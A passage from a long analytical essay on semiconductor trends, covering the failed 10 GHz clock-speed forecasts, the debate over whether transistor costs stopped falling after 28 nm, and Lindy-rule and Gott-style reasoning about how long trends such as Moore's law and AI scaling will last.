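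Intel's other public plans from those years were similar. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported a new transistor that Intel would use to build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. The following June, Intel (2001) promised processors with a billion transistors running at close to 20 GHz in about 2007. *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* (LaPedus, 2003) reported that the company still expected 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade, but also described its engineers as scrambling to deal with power. Rusu's slides reproduce a much lower forecast from the American industry association's roadmap.

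| Forecast | Clock speed | By |
|---|---|---|
| Industry roadmap, in Rusu's slides | 2.7 GHz across the whole chip | 2008 |
| Intel, December 2000 | 10 GHz | 2005 to 2010 |
| Gelsinger, February 2001 | 20 to 30 GHz | 2010 |
| Intel, June 2001 | Nearly 20 GHz | About 2007 |
| Intel, February 2003 | 10 to 20 GHz | End of the decade |

The roadmap's figure is for signals that cross the whole chip, so it isn't quite the same as Intel's advertised clock speed. It was still much closer than any of the others.

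People outside Intel reached the same high numbers by extrapolation. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* pointed out that Intel's previous processor design had started at 150 MHz and would finish near 1.3 GHz, about nine times faster. It concluded that a similar gain from the Pentium 4 was not "too far fetched", which would put the chip at 8 to 10 GHz within five years. This prediction used the simplest form of the argument from the record, and it was wrong.

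Intel was aware of the heat problem throughout. In November 2001 its head of components research, Gerald Marcyk, called power and heat "the biggest issues for this decade". In the same press release, Intel (2001) gave its goal as 25 times the transistors at ten times the speed with no increase in power. If transistors still switched in the same fraction of clock cycles, the energy per switch (the C V² part of the formula) would have to fall 250-fold. That takes about five generations under Dennard scaling, but would take about 16 with the voltage fixed, because only the capacitance would fall.

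### The cancellations of 2004

Tejas, the next processor in Intel's Pentium 4 line, had a launch target of 7 GHz, according to TechSpot. Intel cancelled Tejas and its server version, Jayhawk, in May 2004. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that Intel would instead release dual-core chips 12 to 18 months earlier than planned, and linked the decision to power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency processors at 90 nm.

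Intel's spokesman denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties were the reason. According to IT World Canada, he said the company had realised it could speed up the two-core chips enough for the change to make business sense. But The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times report, says Intel acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". The two accounts are compatible, because two cores would not have made better business sense if one core could still have run at 7 GHz.

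In October, Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that it had promised for the end of that year, and stayed at 3.8 GHz. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* predicted that the company would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006, but it did not.

The Pentium 4's design can't be the whole reason Intel hit the limit, because no competitor with a better design went on to reach 10 GHz. bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time* blames the chip's heat problems on its very long pipeline, the chain of short stages that made its high clock speed possible. The design certainly made things worse, and may explain why Intel hit the limit so abruptly. But Sun had made the same choice as Intel a month earlier, dropping a planned processor to concentrate on one with four cores. By 2006 Naffziger, a designer at Intel's rival AMD, was showing audiences a chart in *High Performance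 Processors in a Power Limited World* on which clock speeds had levelled off across the industry.

Clock speeds have risen a little since. In 2015 a reader checking the AnandTech article's forecast named a 5 GHz AMD chip as the closest anyone had come to it, and in 2016 another replied that IBM had a 5.5 GHz mainframe processor. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, about 1.6 times the speed of the 2004 Pentium 4. At the old pace, speeds would have risen about 200-fold in those 20 years, to more than 700 GHz.

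Single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor runs a single task, has held up better than clock speed because it also depends on how much work the processor completes in each cycle. But most of the earlier gain came from clock speed. In Gelsinger's figures for the 1990s, performance rose 75-fold and clock speed 50-fold, so work per cycle accounted for a factor of only 1.5. Designers who can't raise the clock have to use extra transistors to build a more elaborate core. By Pollack's rule, each doubling of transistors then gives about 1.4 times the performance, or roughly a sixfold gain in a decade if transistor counts double every two years.

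### Whether more cores got around the wall

Many people reply that the industry bypassed this wall. Processors with several cores do more total work than one core did, so computing kept improving even though clock speeds did not. A user in the forum thread *10GHz Processors By 2011* adds up the cores' clock speeds, agreeing that a six-core Intel chip "counts as 20 GHz" and that the industry had therefore beaten the old 10 GHz forecast by a factor of two.

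Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. Power rises with the square of the voltage and with clock speed, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage, so a small cut in speed saves a lot of power. In Naffziger's example, two cores at 85% of the original voltage and speed together do about 1.7 times the work for the same power. By this relationship, they would use 2 × 0.85³, or about 1.23 times the power, so the example also needs power savings from elsewhere, such as lower leakage. Without those savings, equal power would limit each core to 79% of the original speed, and the two would do about 1.6 times the work.

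Extra cores help only if the work can be divided. Nearly every program has some steps that must wait for earlier ones, and extra cores don't speed these up. If these steps make up a fraction s of the work, n cores run the program 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one core, a formula known as Amdahl's law. Naffziger took 10% as a typical fraction. Eight cores then give a speedup of 4.7 instead of 8, and no number of cores can give more than 10. On the same assumption, the six-core chip that "counts as 20 GHz" is equivalent to about 13 GHz. For a program that runs on one core, it is equivalent to a little over 3 GHz.

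In 2006, according to Naffziger, most applications still ran on one core, and the programs that could use many had taken experts ten years or more to develop. The wall therefore affected users of ordinary software. Their programs used to get faster with every new processor, without any work by programmers. Now they had to wait for someone to rewrite the software, if that was possible.

People with naturally parallel work lost little. Servers handle thousands of separate requests, and graphics chips calculate many pixels at once. Running AI models consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can do many of these multiplications at the same time. Gelsinger partly anticipated this. In 2001 he named speech, natural-language recognition and computer vision as technologies that would need "tremendous computing power", and he expected human-interface software to suit special-purpose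 parallel hardware. Nvidia's AI chips, with their thousandfold gain, are hardware of this kind.

The answer depends on what a person wanted from a faster clock. The reply is correct for people who needed more total arithmetic, because they got it another way. But it doesn't save the claim that predicted walls always fall, since the predictions were about power and speed, and clock speed did not recover.

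### What set this prediction apart

In 2001, the record favoured optimists about the heat problem, because engineers had solved every earlier power crisis. In the late 1970s most chips used a type of circuit called nMOS, and as they grew more complex their power rose from about one watt to more than ten. Horowitz and colleagues describe how the industry solved this in the 1980s by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that needed roughly a tenth of the power. Naffziger lists an earlier solution, the replacement of bipolar transistors by nMOS. Applying the Lindy rule in 2004 to the 25-year run of rising clock speeds would have led to the prediction that they would keep rising until about 2029.

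But when nMOS chips overheated, a replacement already existed. Engineers had invented CMOS in 1963 and had about 20 years to learn how to make it. Nothing comparable was ready in 2004. Chipmakers found partial remedies, including the new gate insulators that Intel (2007) announced for its 45 nm chips, but these reduced a different leak, through the gate, and did not let the voltage resume falling as it had before. A doubter could have pointed out in 2001 that there was no convincing candidate to replace CMOS.

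Gelsinger's argument also differed in form from Pountain's. Pountain's forecast that shrinking would stop below 100 nanometres depended on engineers failing to invent something. Gelsinger, like Moore in 1975, worked from the trends themselves. He multiplied together several that everyone in his audience accepted, and the result was a 5,000-watt laptop chip. No invention would make that acceptable, so at least one of the trends could not continue.

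An argument like that doesn't show which trend will stop, and Gelsinger guessed wrong. He expected better design to keep clock speeds rising along with everything else, so a reader who believed his whole paper would have expected a 20 GHz processor. Trouble also came sooner than he expected. He had spoken of serious trouble by the end of the decade, but Intel cancelled Tejas a little over three years after his talk.

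## A disputed case: the cost of a transistor stopped falling

Clock speed is easy to check because chipmakers advertise it, but the cost of a transistor is a trade secret. Chipmakers don't publish what they spend on a wafer, contract manufacturers don't publish what they charge for one, and most public estimates come from people who have something to sell. Yet any verdict on Moore's law depends on that cost, because it was the subject of Moore's 1965 paper. If smaller transistors are no longer cheaper, the law has ended in its original sense, even though density is still growing.

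### Why each generation used to be cheaper

Flamm writes the cost of making a transistor as the product of two quantities:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

"Good" silicon is silicon that ends up in working chips, so a process that spoils many chips has a higher cost per unit of good area. The formula leaves out packaging and testing.

For decades, each new node roughly halved the area per transistor, while the processing cost per area rose only slightly. If the processing cost per area stays constant, the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year when the area halves every three years, and by 29% when it halves every two. Flamm therefore takes 20 to 30% a year as the historical rate. Memory chip prices fell even faster before 1985, by more than 40% a year, partly because designers also found more compact layouts for the memory cell.

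Processing costs rose surprisingly little, given that each node needed more steps and better machines. This was partly because factories periodically moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost of each step over more chips. A wafer 300 millimetres across has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer. The effect is roughly visible in figures that Intel showed investors in 2012, in which the cost of a transistor fell by about 50% at the 130 nm node, by 68% at 90 nm, when Intel had the larger wafers, and by 51% at 65 nm.

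Chipmakers expected to adopt 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm node, which would have increased wafer area by another factor of 2.25. Those wafers never arrived to bring down the cost of processing each unit of area, and it kept rising. According to figures Intel gave investors in 2015, its cost per area grew by 5 to 8% a year after 2002 and by 14% a year on the way to the 14 nm node. By 2014 it was 2.5 times its 2002 level. A new node could still make transistors cheaper, but only if density rose faster than the cost per area.

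### The claim that 28 nm was the last cheaper node

In March 2014, Zvi Or-Bach argued in *28 nm* that this condition no longer held. He noted that most people who predicted the end of Moore's law expected it at the 7 nm node in 2020, but he thought it had already come at 28 nm. He said manufacturers could still make transistors smaller, but not cheaper, and most chips would cost more on a newer node. He specified a quantity and a threshold, so his claim can be scored. He also had an interest in it, since he runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking circuits in layers as an alternative to shrinking them.

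Chip buyers had already noticed what Or-Bach described. Many chip designers own no factories and pay contract manufacturers, called foundries, to make their chips. Flamm reports that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all complained publicly that the usual cost declines had slowed or stopped. Nvidia and AMD also acted on this by skipping the 20 nm generation for their graphics chips and staying on 28 nm from 2011 until 2016. In 2015 the marketing director of Samsung's foundry business said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would continue to rise. Samsung was trying to sell 14 nm manufacturing, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its cost.

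The charts of rising cost that circulated in those years are weaker evidence because they all repeated one estimate. Greg Yeric of ARM Research discussed the charts in December 2015, in the opening keynote of the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), the leading conference on transistors. According to McLellan's *Moore's Law at 50* (2016), he objected that all of them came from a single report by the consulting firm IBS, and that the report rested on a model.

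Yeric also thought that forecasters relied too heavily on early data from new nodes, before manufacturers had learned to make more of the chips work. He said the next printing machines would be 50% faster, which would cut a large part of the cost. Yeric worked for ARM, which licenses processor designs, and McLellan was writing on the blog of his employer, Cadence, which sells chip-design software. Both companies benefit when customers move to new nodes.

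In Yeric's own graph, the cost per transistor fell substantially for chips made in runs of 100 million, but much less for runs of 300,000. The difference comes mainly from fixed costs. Printing a chip requires a set of masks, the patterned plates that define each layer, and the set costs the same whether it prints one wafer or a million.

By a rough calculation from Flamm's figures, masks added less than 4% to the cost of processing a wafer at the 130 nm node and about a third at 14 nm, if each set of masks is used for 5,000 wafers. He describes that as a relatively high volume at recent nodes. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm, which comes to $90 to $140 per wafer at 130 nm and $2,000 to $3,600 at 14 nm. He puts the cost of processing a wafer at $2,500 to $4,000 for 130 nm and roughly $6,200 to $10,000 for 14 nm.

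The cost of designing a chip also rose, from under $30 million at 90 nm to $270 million at 16/14 nm, according to a study by the research firm Gartner that Flamm cites. He thinks the charts of rising cost probably include both of these fixed costs, while the foundries' figures leave them out. That would explain much of the disagreement.

### Intel's figures

Intel provided the main evidence against a stall. William Holt, the head of its manufacturing group, showed investors a chart of falling costs in 2015 and repeated the argument at a conference the following February (Holt 2016, *Moore's Law*). He used the same formula as Flamm and agreed that the cost per area was rising, recently at a faster rate. But he said that density had also grown faster than usual, which kept the cost of a transistor on its historical trend. In the numbers that Flamm read off the 2015 chart, the cost per area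 rose 29% at the 14 nm node and the area per transistor fell by a little over half, which made a transistor 38% cheaper.

Three years earlier, Intel had shown its investors a different history. If a transistor at 90 nm costs 100, one at 22 nm costs 11 in the 2012 chart and 26 in the 2015 chart. In the 2012 chart, the decline in cost slowed from about 30% a year until 2007 to about 18% a year afterwards. In the 2015 chart, costs had fallen by only 12 to 18% a year since 90 nm, and the decline then sped up slightly at 14 nm.

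The two versions are fairly close for 2007 to 2012 and disagree mostly about earlier years. A critic of the 2015 chart can be right even if Intel's costs were still falling, as long as the trend looked unbroken only because Intel had revised the earlier declines downward. Flamm thinks the revision probably came from a change of definition. Intel seems to have switched from measuring the area per transistor on actual chips to using a theoretical figure, which ignores the extra space that wiring takes up.

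Even so, Intel's costs may well have fallen while those of foundry customers did not. Intel made perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014 and used a single design with one set of masks for many models, so the fixed costs that were a burden for smaller companies were negligible per chip. Its chart also projected a further 41% cut at the 10 nm node, which Intel reached late.

### Evidence from prices

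Because outsiders can't observe costs, Flamm also looked at prices. If competition is strong, a fall in cost should eventually lower prices. He found that the prices of several kinds of chip were falling much more slowly than before.

| Product | Earlier change per year | Later change per year |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM (computer memory), Korean export prices | −38% (2005–2011) | +2% (2011–2016) |
| Memory chips, Japanese producer prices | −29% (2005–2011) | −14% (2011–2016) |
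| Foundry wafers, adjusted for quality | −16% (2005) | −8% (2010) |
| Intel desktop processors, adjusted for quality | −37% (2006–2009) | −3% (2010–2014) |

The foundry series ends in 2010, before the 20 nm node, so it can't be used to test what chip designers said about that node. Three other economists, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, disputed the processor series. They argued that from 2006 Intel kept its list prices steady and quietly gave discounts on older chips. They therefore used only recently introduced models, and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year in both 2000–2008 and 2008–2012.

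Flamm tested this with retail prices for 163 Intel processors sold online between 2000 and 2010. If Intel had begun to discount older chips heavily, their retail prices should have started to diverge from their list prices. He found no such change, though he acknowledges that retail prices don't reveal what large computer makers paid. He attributes the other team's result mainly to their use of benchmark scores, which measure how fast a processor runs standard programs, instead of a fuller list of the chip's features.

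Even an accurate price series wouldn't show whether the cost of a transistor had stopped falling, because higher profit margins alone can stop prices from falling. Around 2010, when its rival AMD was weak, Intel began a campaign to raise its margins. The memory figures are more persuasive evidence about cost because several companies sell nearly identical memory chips, although by 2011 three of them made most of the world's DRAM.

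### Google's chart of 2023

Milind Shah of Google presented new support for the claim about 28 nm at IEDM in 2023, with a chart of the cost of 100 million logic gates (small groups of transistors) at each node. According to his slide, cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm" and remained flat with each generation. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the line as flat or even rising. Google buys chips and has no evident reason to make new nodes look worse than they are.

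Most people know the chart through Or-Bach, who presented it in Semiconductor Digest as proof that he had been right in 2014. His article doesn't say where Shah's numbers came from, so Yeric's objection may still apply. A second chart built from the same kind of model would not be an independent test. Another buyer, Eben Upton, who runs the low-cost computer maker Raspberry Pi, gives the chart a little support. A reader of the Tom's Hardware article quotes a 2019 interview in which Upton said that 28 nm had the lowest cost per transistor and would continue to for the foreseeable future.

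PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* objected that the claim doesn't fit what people pay. Nvidia's GK104 graphics chip of 2012, made at 28 nm, had 3.5 billion transistors. The AD104 of the early 2020s, from the 5 nm generation, has about 35 billion. Cards with the newer chip cost more, but nowhere near ten times as much.

Retail prices for graphics cards include memory, circuit boards and profit, so this comparison is loose. Wafer prices allow a closer one, because both chips are a little under 300 square millimetres and about as many of each fit on a wafer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured TSMC prices of $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer and $16,000 for a 5 nm wafer. If the 5 nm wafer costs 5.3 times as much and carries ten times as many transistors, each transistor costs a little over half as much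 as on the 28 nm wafer.

This estimate leaves out masks and faulty chips and uses rumoured prices, but it suggests that Shah's flat line may be too pessimistic for a large, densely packed chip. Even so, a fall of 47% over about 11 years is only about 6% a year, compared with a historical rate of 20 to 30%.

### Wafer prices at 2 nm

TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm node, N2, at the end of 2025. Commentators have argued that a transistor on it costs about 30% more than on the previous node, because the wafer costs 50% more and holds only 15% more transistors per unit of area. The arithmetic is easy to check with Flamm's formula, using the wafer's price in place of its processing cost:

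1.50 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30

The density figure is reasonably secure. TSMC claims more than 1.15 times the chip density of its previous 3 nm node, and SemiWiki notes that the comparison seems to be with N3E, a later version of that node, not the original N3. According to Tom's Hardware, the 15% gain applies to chips that mix logic, memory and analog circuits, and a chip made only of logic could gain up to 20%. A 20% gain would reduce the increase in cost per transistor to 25%.

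Wafer prices are much less certain. EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* (2025), relying on media reports, gave about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and at least $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer. A week later, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cited supply-chain sources saying that 3 nm wafers were selling for $25,000 to $27,000. It also put the 2 nm price at about $30,000, so the increase was only 10 to 20%. At TrendForce's prices, a 2 nm transistor costs between 4% less and 4% more than a 3 nm one.

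Both reports could be roughly right if TSMC has raised its 3 nm price since launch. The rumoured price in late 2022 was $18,000 to $20,000. An N2 transistor would then cost about 30% more than an N3 transistor did at launch, and about the same as an N3 transistor did in late 2025. The widely quoted 30% is therefore an upper estimate for a customer choosing between the two nodes. A new node has not brought a meaningful saving under either set of prices.

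The next node, A16, looks worse for buyers if the rumours are right. TSMC promises up to 1.10 times the chip density of N2P, an improved version of N2. If a wafer costs $45,000 instead of $30,000, each transistor costs at least 36% more. Tom's Hardware advises caution about the $45,000 figure because the original newspaper report mentioned only "more advanced" nodes, not A16. Prices also vary by customer, and Apple probably pays less than others.

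TSMC's A16 process moves the wiring that supplies power to the back of the wafer, which adds manufacturing steps but should cut power use by 15 to 20%. For a company whose chips consume kilowatts, that saving may be worth more than a cheaper transistor.

### Bajarin's estimate

*Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, by the analyst Ben Bajarin (2026), gives the most detailed recent estimate. It puts the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.4 on TSMC's N5 node and about $11 on A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. Bajarin says he is more confident of the direction than of the exact level. In his account, the cost per transistor fell only slightly for years, up to N3E, and began to rise at N2. He sells the full report, which includes advice on which stocks to favour, and only subscribers can see its method.

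His figures can be roughly tested against the rumoured wafer prices, which rise from $16,000 at N5 to $45,000 at A16, a factor of 2.8. TSMC's claimed density gains from N3E to N2 and from N2P to A16 multiply to a factor of about 1.27. SemiAnalysis, another firm of chip analysts, estimated a density gain of 56% at best from N5 to the original N3. Together these gains roughly double the density between N5 and A16.

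The cost of a billion transistors would then rise from $5.40 to about $7.70, near the bottom of Bajarin's range. It would reach $11 only if a large part of the chip had failed to shrink or many more of the finished chips were faulty. Both are plausible for very large AI chips, where a single defect can ruin a lot of silicon.

SemiAnalysis disagrees with the strictest version of the 28 nm claim. It compared N3's 56% density gain with a 35% rise in wafer cost and concluded that cost per transistor improved by about 15%, the weakest result for a major node in more than 50 years. That improvement requires the full density gain. With the same rise in wafer cost, a chip that became only 30% denser would cost about 4% more per transistor. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to analyse them, has modelled TSMC's costs and prices from factory data, but the figures in its *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer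 Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) are available only to customers.

### What TSMC charges and what it spends

All the estimates for N2 and A16 above rest on wafer prices, which are what customers such as Nvidia or Apple pay. TSMC's own cost is much lower. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC reported a gross margin of 67.7%, so production cost about 32 cents per dollar of revenue. That margin is an average over all its nodes, and N2 made up just 3% of wafer revenue, so it is weak evidence about N2's margin. New nodes are usually less profitable at first.

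TSMC has been raising prices even on processes it already runs. TechNode (2026) reported a planned increase of up to 15% for 3 nm wafers in the second half of the year, with demand exceeding supply. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) reported that the 2027 increase would also cover older nodes, and that a TSMC spokesperson called the decision "not opportunistic". When a foundry charges 10% more for an unchanged process, each transistor costs its customers 10% more even though engineers have not run into any new obstacle.

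Part of the recent rise therefore reflects scarcity. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices*, attributes the two companies' greater pricing power to demand for AI chips, and adds that Rapidus, a new competitor, aims to undercut them at 2 nm. If AI demand weakened or a competitor succeeded, some of the increase could reverse, but not all of it, because the newest nodes need more equipment and more steps. Nobody outside TSMC can say how much of the increase comes from scarcity and how much from production costs, so Bajarin's doubling is better evidence of what buyers will pay than of what transistors cost to make.

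### Which chips are affected

The case for a stall is strongest for chips that sell in small numbers. Although Yeric was sceptical of the IBS charts and Flamm took the complaints behind them seriously, both concluded that low-volume products gain little or nothing from new nodes. When Flamm was writing, the industry was adding capacity for old 200 mm wafers, a step he calls historically unprecedented. Companies would have had little reason to do that if newer nodes had been cheaper for everyone.

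The case that costs stopped falling is also strong for the fast memory on the same chip as the processor. SemiAnalysis reports that the cells of this memory are the same size on N3E as on N5, so any increase in the wafer price makes each cell more expensive. Makers of flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, stopped shrinking the cells and began stacking them vertically because that was cheaper. In Flamm's data, flash prices still fell by 6 to 13% a year from 2011 to 2016, though more slowly than before.

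For large logic chips made in high volume, the evidence fits a slow decline in cost per transistor after 28 nm that ended at about 3 nm. Intel's processors are a partial exception until at least 2014, if its charts are accurate. Or-Bach was right that the old rate of decline was over for foundry customers, since no estimate of their costs shows a decline close to 20% a year after 28 nm. But he probably went too far in saying that their costs could not fall at all.

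Performance per dollar kept improving, because a buyer can gain from more transistors, better designs and lower power even when each transistor costs the same. The improvement slowed for ordinary processors. Using the standard test of single-task speed, Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors got faster at integer work, such as compiling programs, by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, about 33% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. PC Gamer found that Intel's top desktop processor cost around $550 when its article appeared, no more than its counterpart ten years earlier, and had over ten times as many transistors. Intel had stopped routinely publishing transistor counts, so the newer count is presumably an estimate.

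For AI chips the gains were far larger. Nvidia's chips improved a thousandfold in a decade, mostly through design, so the price of a chip would have had to rise a thousandfold to cancel the gain. Bajarin says buyers of these chips can afford the newest nodes because they now care about the work done per watt and per dollar, not the cost of a transistor. He thinks that without AI, the newest nodes might have had to pause or slow drastically, because no other market was large enough to absorb the rising cost.

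## What a run of failed predictions can show about the next one

Clock speeds have stopped rising and transistors have stopped getting much cheaper, but transistor density is still growing. Every forecast that this growth would have ended by now was wrong. That record is weaker evidence against the next such forecast than optimists think, because the earlier forecasts would have failed even if growth were about to end.

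### Why expired predictions are always false

If a trend is still running, every prediction that it would have stopped by now has failed. This is true whether the trend will stop next month or last another century.

Suppose a doubter predicts every year that a trend will end within ten years, and the trend lasts sixty years. Of the sixty predictions, the first fifty are false and the last ten are true, so one in six is right. But an observer in the final year can check only the fifty that have expired, all of which are false. If the observer therefore dismisses the ten that are still open, he will be wrong about all of them.

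The number of failed predictions therefore adds no evidence beyond the fact that the trend has lasted. Suppose a trend has run for thirty years and its hazard is either 1% or 10% a year. It had a 74% chance of lasting that long with the lower hazard and a 4% chance with the higher one, so its survival favours the lower hazard by about 17 to 1. If people had made twenty predictions that it would end within those thirty years, its survival would make all twenty false under either hazard, and the ratio would still be 17 to 1.

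We can still learn something about the forecasters, because the trend's survival guarantees that every expired prediction of its end was false, but not that anyone made one. If doubters predict an end as often in safe years as in dangerous ones, their warnings are no evidence either way. A listener should then keep the estimate they would have made without the warnings, rather than conclude that an end is less likely.

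Treating the failures as repeated trials, like coin tosses, is also a mistake. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) explains the standard method for real repeated trials, which comes from Laplace. Someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white, putting each one back, and the first n are all white. If every mix was equally likely to begin with, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). For the doubter's fifty failures, this formula gives the next prediction about a 2% chance of coming true.

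But all fifty predictions depend on a single event, the end of one trend. If the trend had stopped in year 30, the ten predictions made just before then would have come true together. A doubter who made predictions twice a year instead of once would have a hundred failures, and the same formula would give the next prediction only a 1% chance of coming true, although nothing about the trend had changed. Real forecasters also copy each other, as the people who circulated the charts of rising transistor cost did.

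### What a trend's age can show

The evidence that remains is that the trend has lasted for n years. To use it, let k be the hazard, and assume that it is constant but unknown. For a given k, the chance of lasting n years is e^(−kn). Since we don't know k, we average this over every value from zero up to some maximum K, treating them all as equally likely:

chance of lasting n years = (1 − e^(−Kn)) / (Kn) ≈ 1 / (Kn)

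The approximation is close once Kn is more than about four. By the same formula, the chance of lasting n + x years is about 1 / (K(n + x)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a trend which has already lasted n years will last x more:

chance of lasting x more years = n / (n + x)

The unknown maximum K cancels out. When x equals n, the chance is one half, which is the Lindy rule. The formula also implies an estimated hazard of 1/n per year at age n, which falls as the trend gets older. As Ord explains, each year of survival is evidence against the higher hazards, so our estimate falls even though the true hazard stays the same.

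Scott Alexander applied this rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He agrees with people who point out that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-shape, but replies that it need not flatten at the moment someone happens to be analysing it. He mocks a team that fitted an S-shaped curve to AI progress shortly before a new model exceeded it. He writes that the best way to predict when a trend will flatten is to understand the process behind it, and that someone who doesn't understand the process should expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

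Alexander dates AI's "scaling era" from 2019, so it was seven years old. That gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within two years. If it began in 2017, a date he also mentions, the chance is 18%.

The choice between two versions of the rule makes a bigger difference. Alexander says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but in the version behind his 22%, seven years is the median and the average is infinite. Benoît Mandelbrot, the mathematician who named the rule, and Nassim Taleb, who popularised it, both meant the average. Ord cites a proof that their version needs a different formula, in which the chance of lasting x more years is (n/(n + x))². By that formula, the chance that AI scaling ends within two years is 40%.

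Counting from Moore's 1965 paper, growth in transistor density is 61 years old and has a 14% chance of stopping within ten years. But Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to 2014, so the present, slower pace of growth is about 12 years old and has a 45% chance of changing within ten years.

These numbers imply an even chance that AI scaling, as Alexander dates it, will end by 2033, so anyone who accepts them has to give up the strong claim that predicted walls always fall.

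### One miss, and a fairer test

In 2004, Intel's clock speeds had been rising for 25 years, so the rule gave a 2/27 (7%) chance that the rise would end within two years. It ended that year. One miss like this doesn't refute the rule, since a forecaster who gives many different events a 7% chance should expect about one in fourteen to happen.

This miss is even weaker evidence than that, since clock speed is a standard example only because it stopped. The rule always gives 7% when a trend that will last 27 years has two years left. Choosing that moment guarantees a miss, just as choosing a trend that is still running guarantees a list of failed predictions that it would end.

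*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* proposes testing the rule more fairly by taking a technology that has already ended and applying the rule in each year of its existence. Its example is the wooden cart in which swimmers changed at the beach. The earliest evidence for these carts is from 1735, and they had almost disappeared by the early 1920s. In 1915, the rule would have given 2095 as the median estimate for their end.

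Early in a technology's life, the rule instead predicts too early an end. For clock speed, applying it in 1985 would have given a median end date of 1991, 13 years too early. Applying it in 1998 would have given 2017, 13 years too late. Ord shows that if we estimate everything's remaining life once a year, half the estimates will be too short and half too long, whatever the true pattern of lifetimes. He adds that they can still be poor estimates, because they can be very wrong in both directions.

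In the clock-speed case, the rule left out the published evidence on leakage and heat. A forecaster who had used that evidence to put the chance of a stop at 50% would have given the stop about seven times the probability that the rule did.

### Gott's formula and its critics

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) reached the same formula without mentioning hazards. He started from the Copernican principle, the idea that we should not expect to be in a special place, and applied it to time. If there is nothing special about the moment at which we observe something, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life and will last at least as long again. Ord relates that Gott first used the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when he estimated that the wall would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

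Gott usually predicts how much longer something will last as a 95% range, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times it. Gott (2007) reports in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that the range held for 295 of the 312 world leaders in power in May 1993 whose cases he considered settled, or 94.55%. It also held for every Broadway and off-Broadway show on his list that had closed. These are real successes, but the range is very wide. For transistor density, it runs from about 19 months to 2,379 years.

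The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that Gott's reasoning doesn't support predictions at all. He points out that Gott's 50% applies to something whose age we don't know. Suppose we know a certain kind of trend always lasts exactly 20 years. If we come across one in progress, there is an even chance that it is in its first half. Once we learn it is 15 years old, we know it has five years left, and Gott's formula, which gives a median of 15 more years, is no use.

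Caves argues that the correct calculation starts from what we believed about total lifetimes before we learned the trend's age. The age only rules out shorter lifetimes. Gott's formula then follows only if we began by giving a lifetime T a weight proportional to 1/T². A constant hazard, with every value of the hazard equally likely, produces exactly those weights, so the derivation above meets Caves's condition. But those weights are an assumption, and we can't confirm them from the trend's age.

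Gott also gives a derivation that starts by weighting each possible lifetime T by 1/T. Caves rejects it because we are more likely to come across long-lasting things in progress, and correcting for this changes the answer. Gott replies that the correction is right when we have data on lifetimes, but not when we start from ignorance.

In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. By Gott's formula, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs older than ten, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, saying he didn't do bets. By June 2008 all six dogs had died. Gott answers that the formula works for a dog chosen at random, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are "special by definition". He expected his 95% range to hold for at least 22 of the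 24.

People bring up Moore's law in arguments about walls because it has lasted so long, so by Gott's own standard his formula shouldn't apply to it. Gott makes a similar exception for weddings, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin.

Caves accepts the formula as the best guess when we can't identify any time scale on which the thing might end, but he thinks we can identify one for most human activities.

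### When the hazard rises with age

The Lindy rule can also fail because things wear out. *The Lindy Effect* (Cook, 2012) compares three cases. A person's hazard rises with age, so older people have fewer years left. An atom's hazard is constant, so its age doesn't help predict when it will decay. Cook puts technologies in a third group, whose hazard falls with age.

Trends in chipmaking may become more likely to end as they continue, because each wall has cost more to get past than the last one and transistors are getting closer to the size of atoms.

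Ord works out how much this matters. If the hazard rises in proportion to some power of age, and we are still uncertain about its overall size, older things still have longer expected futures. This holds even though we know that they are getting more fragile, because survival remains evidence that this one was robust to begin with. But the expected future is shorter than the simple rule suggests, and if the hazard rises exponentially the effect disappears. The same method gives these figures for density, counted from 1965:

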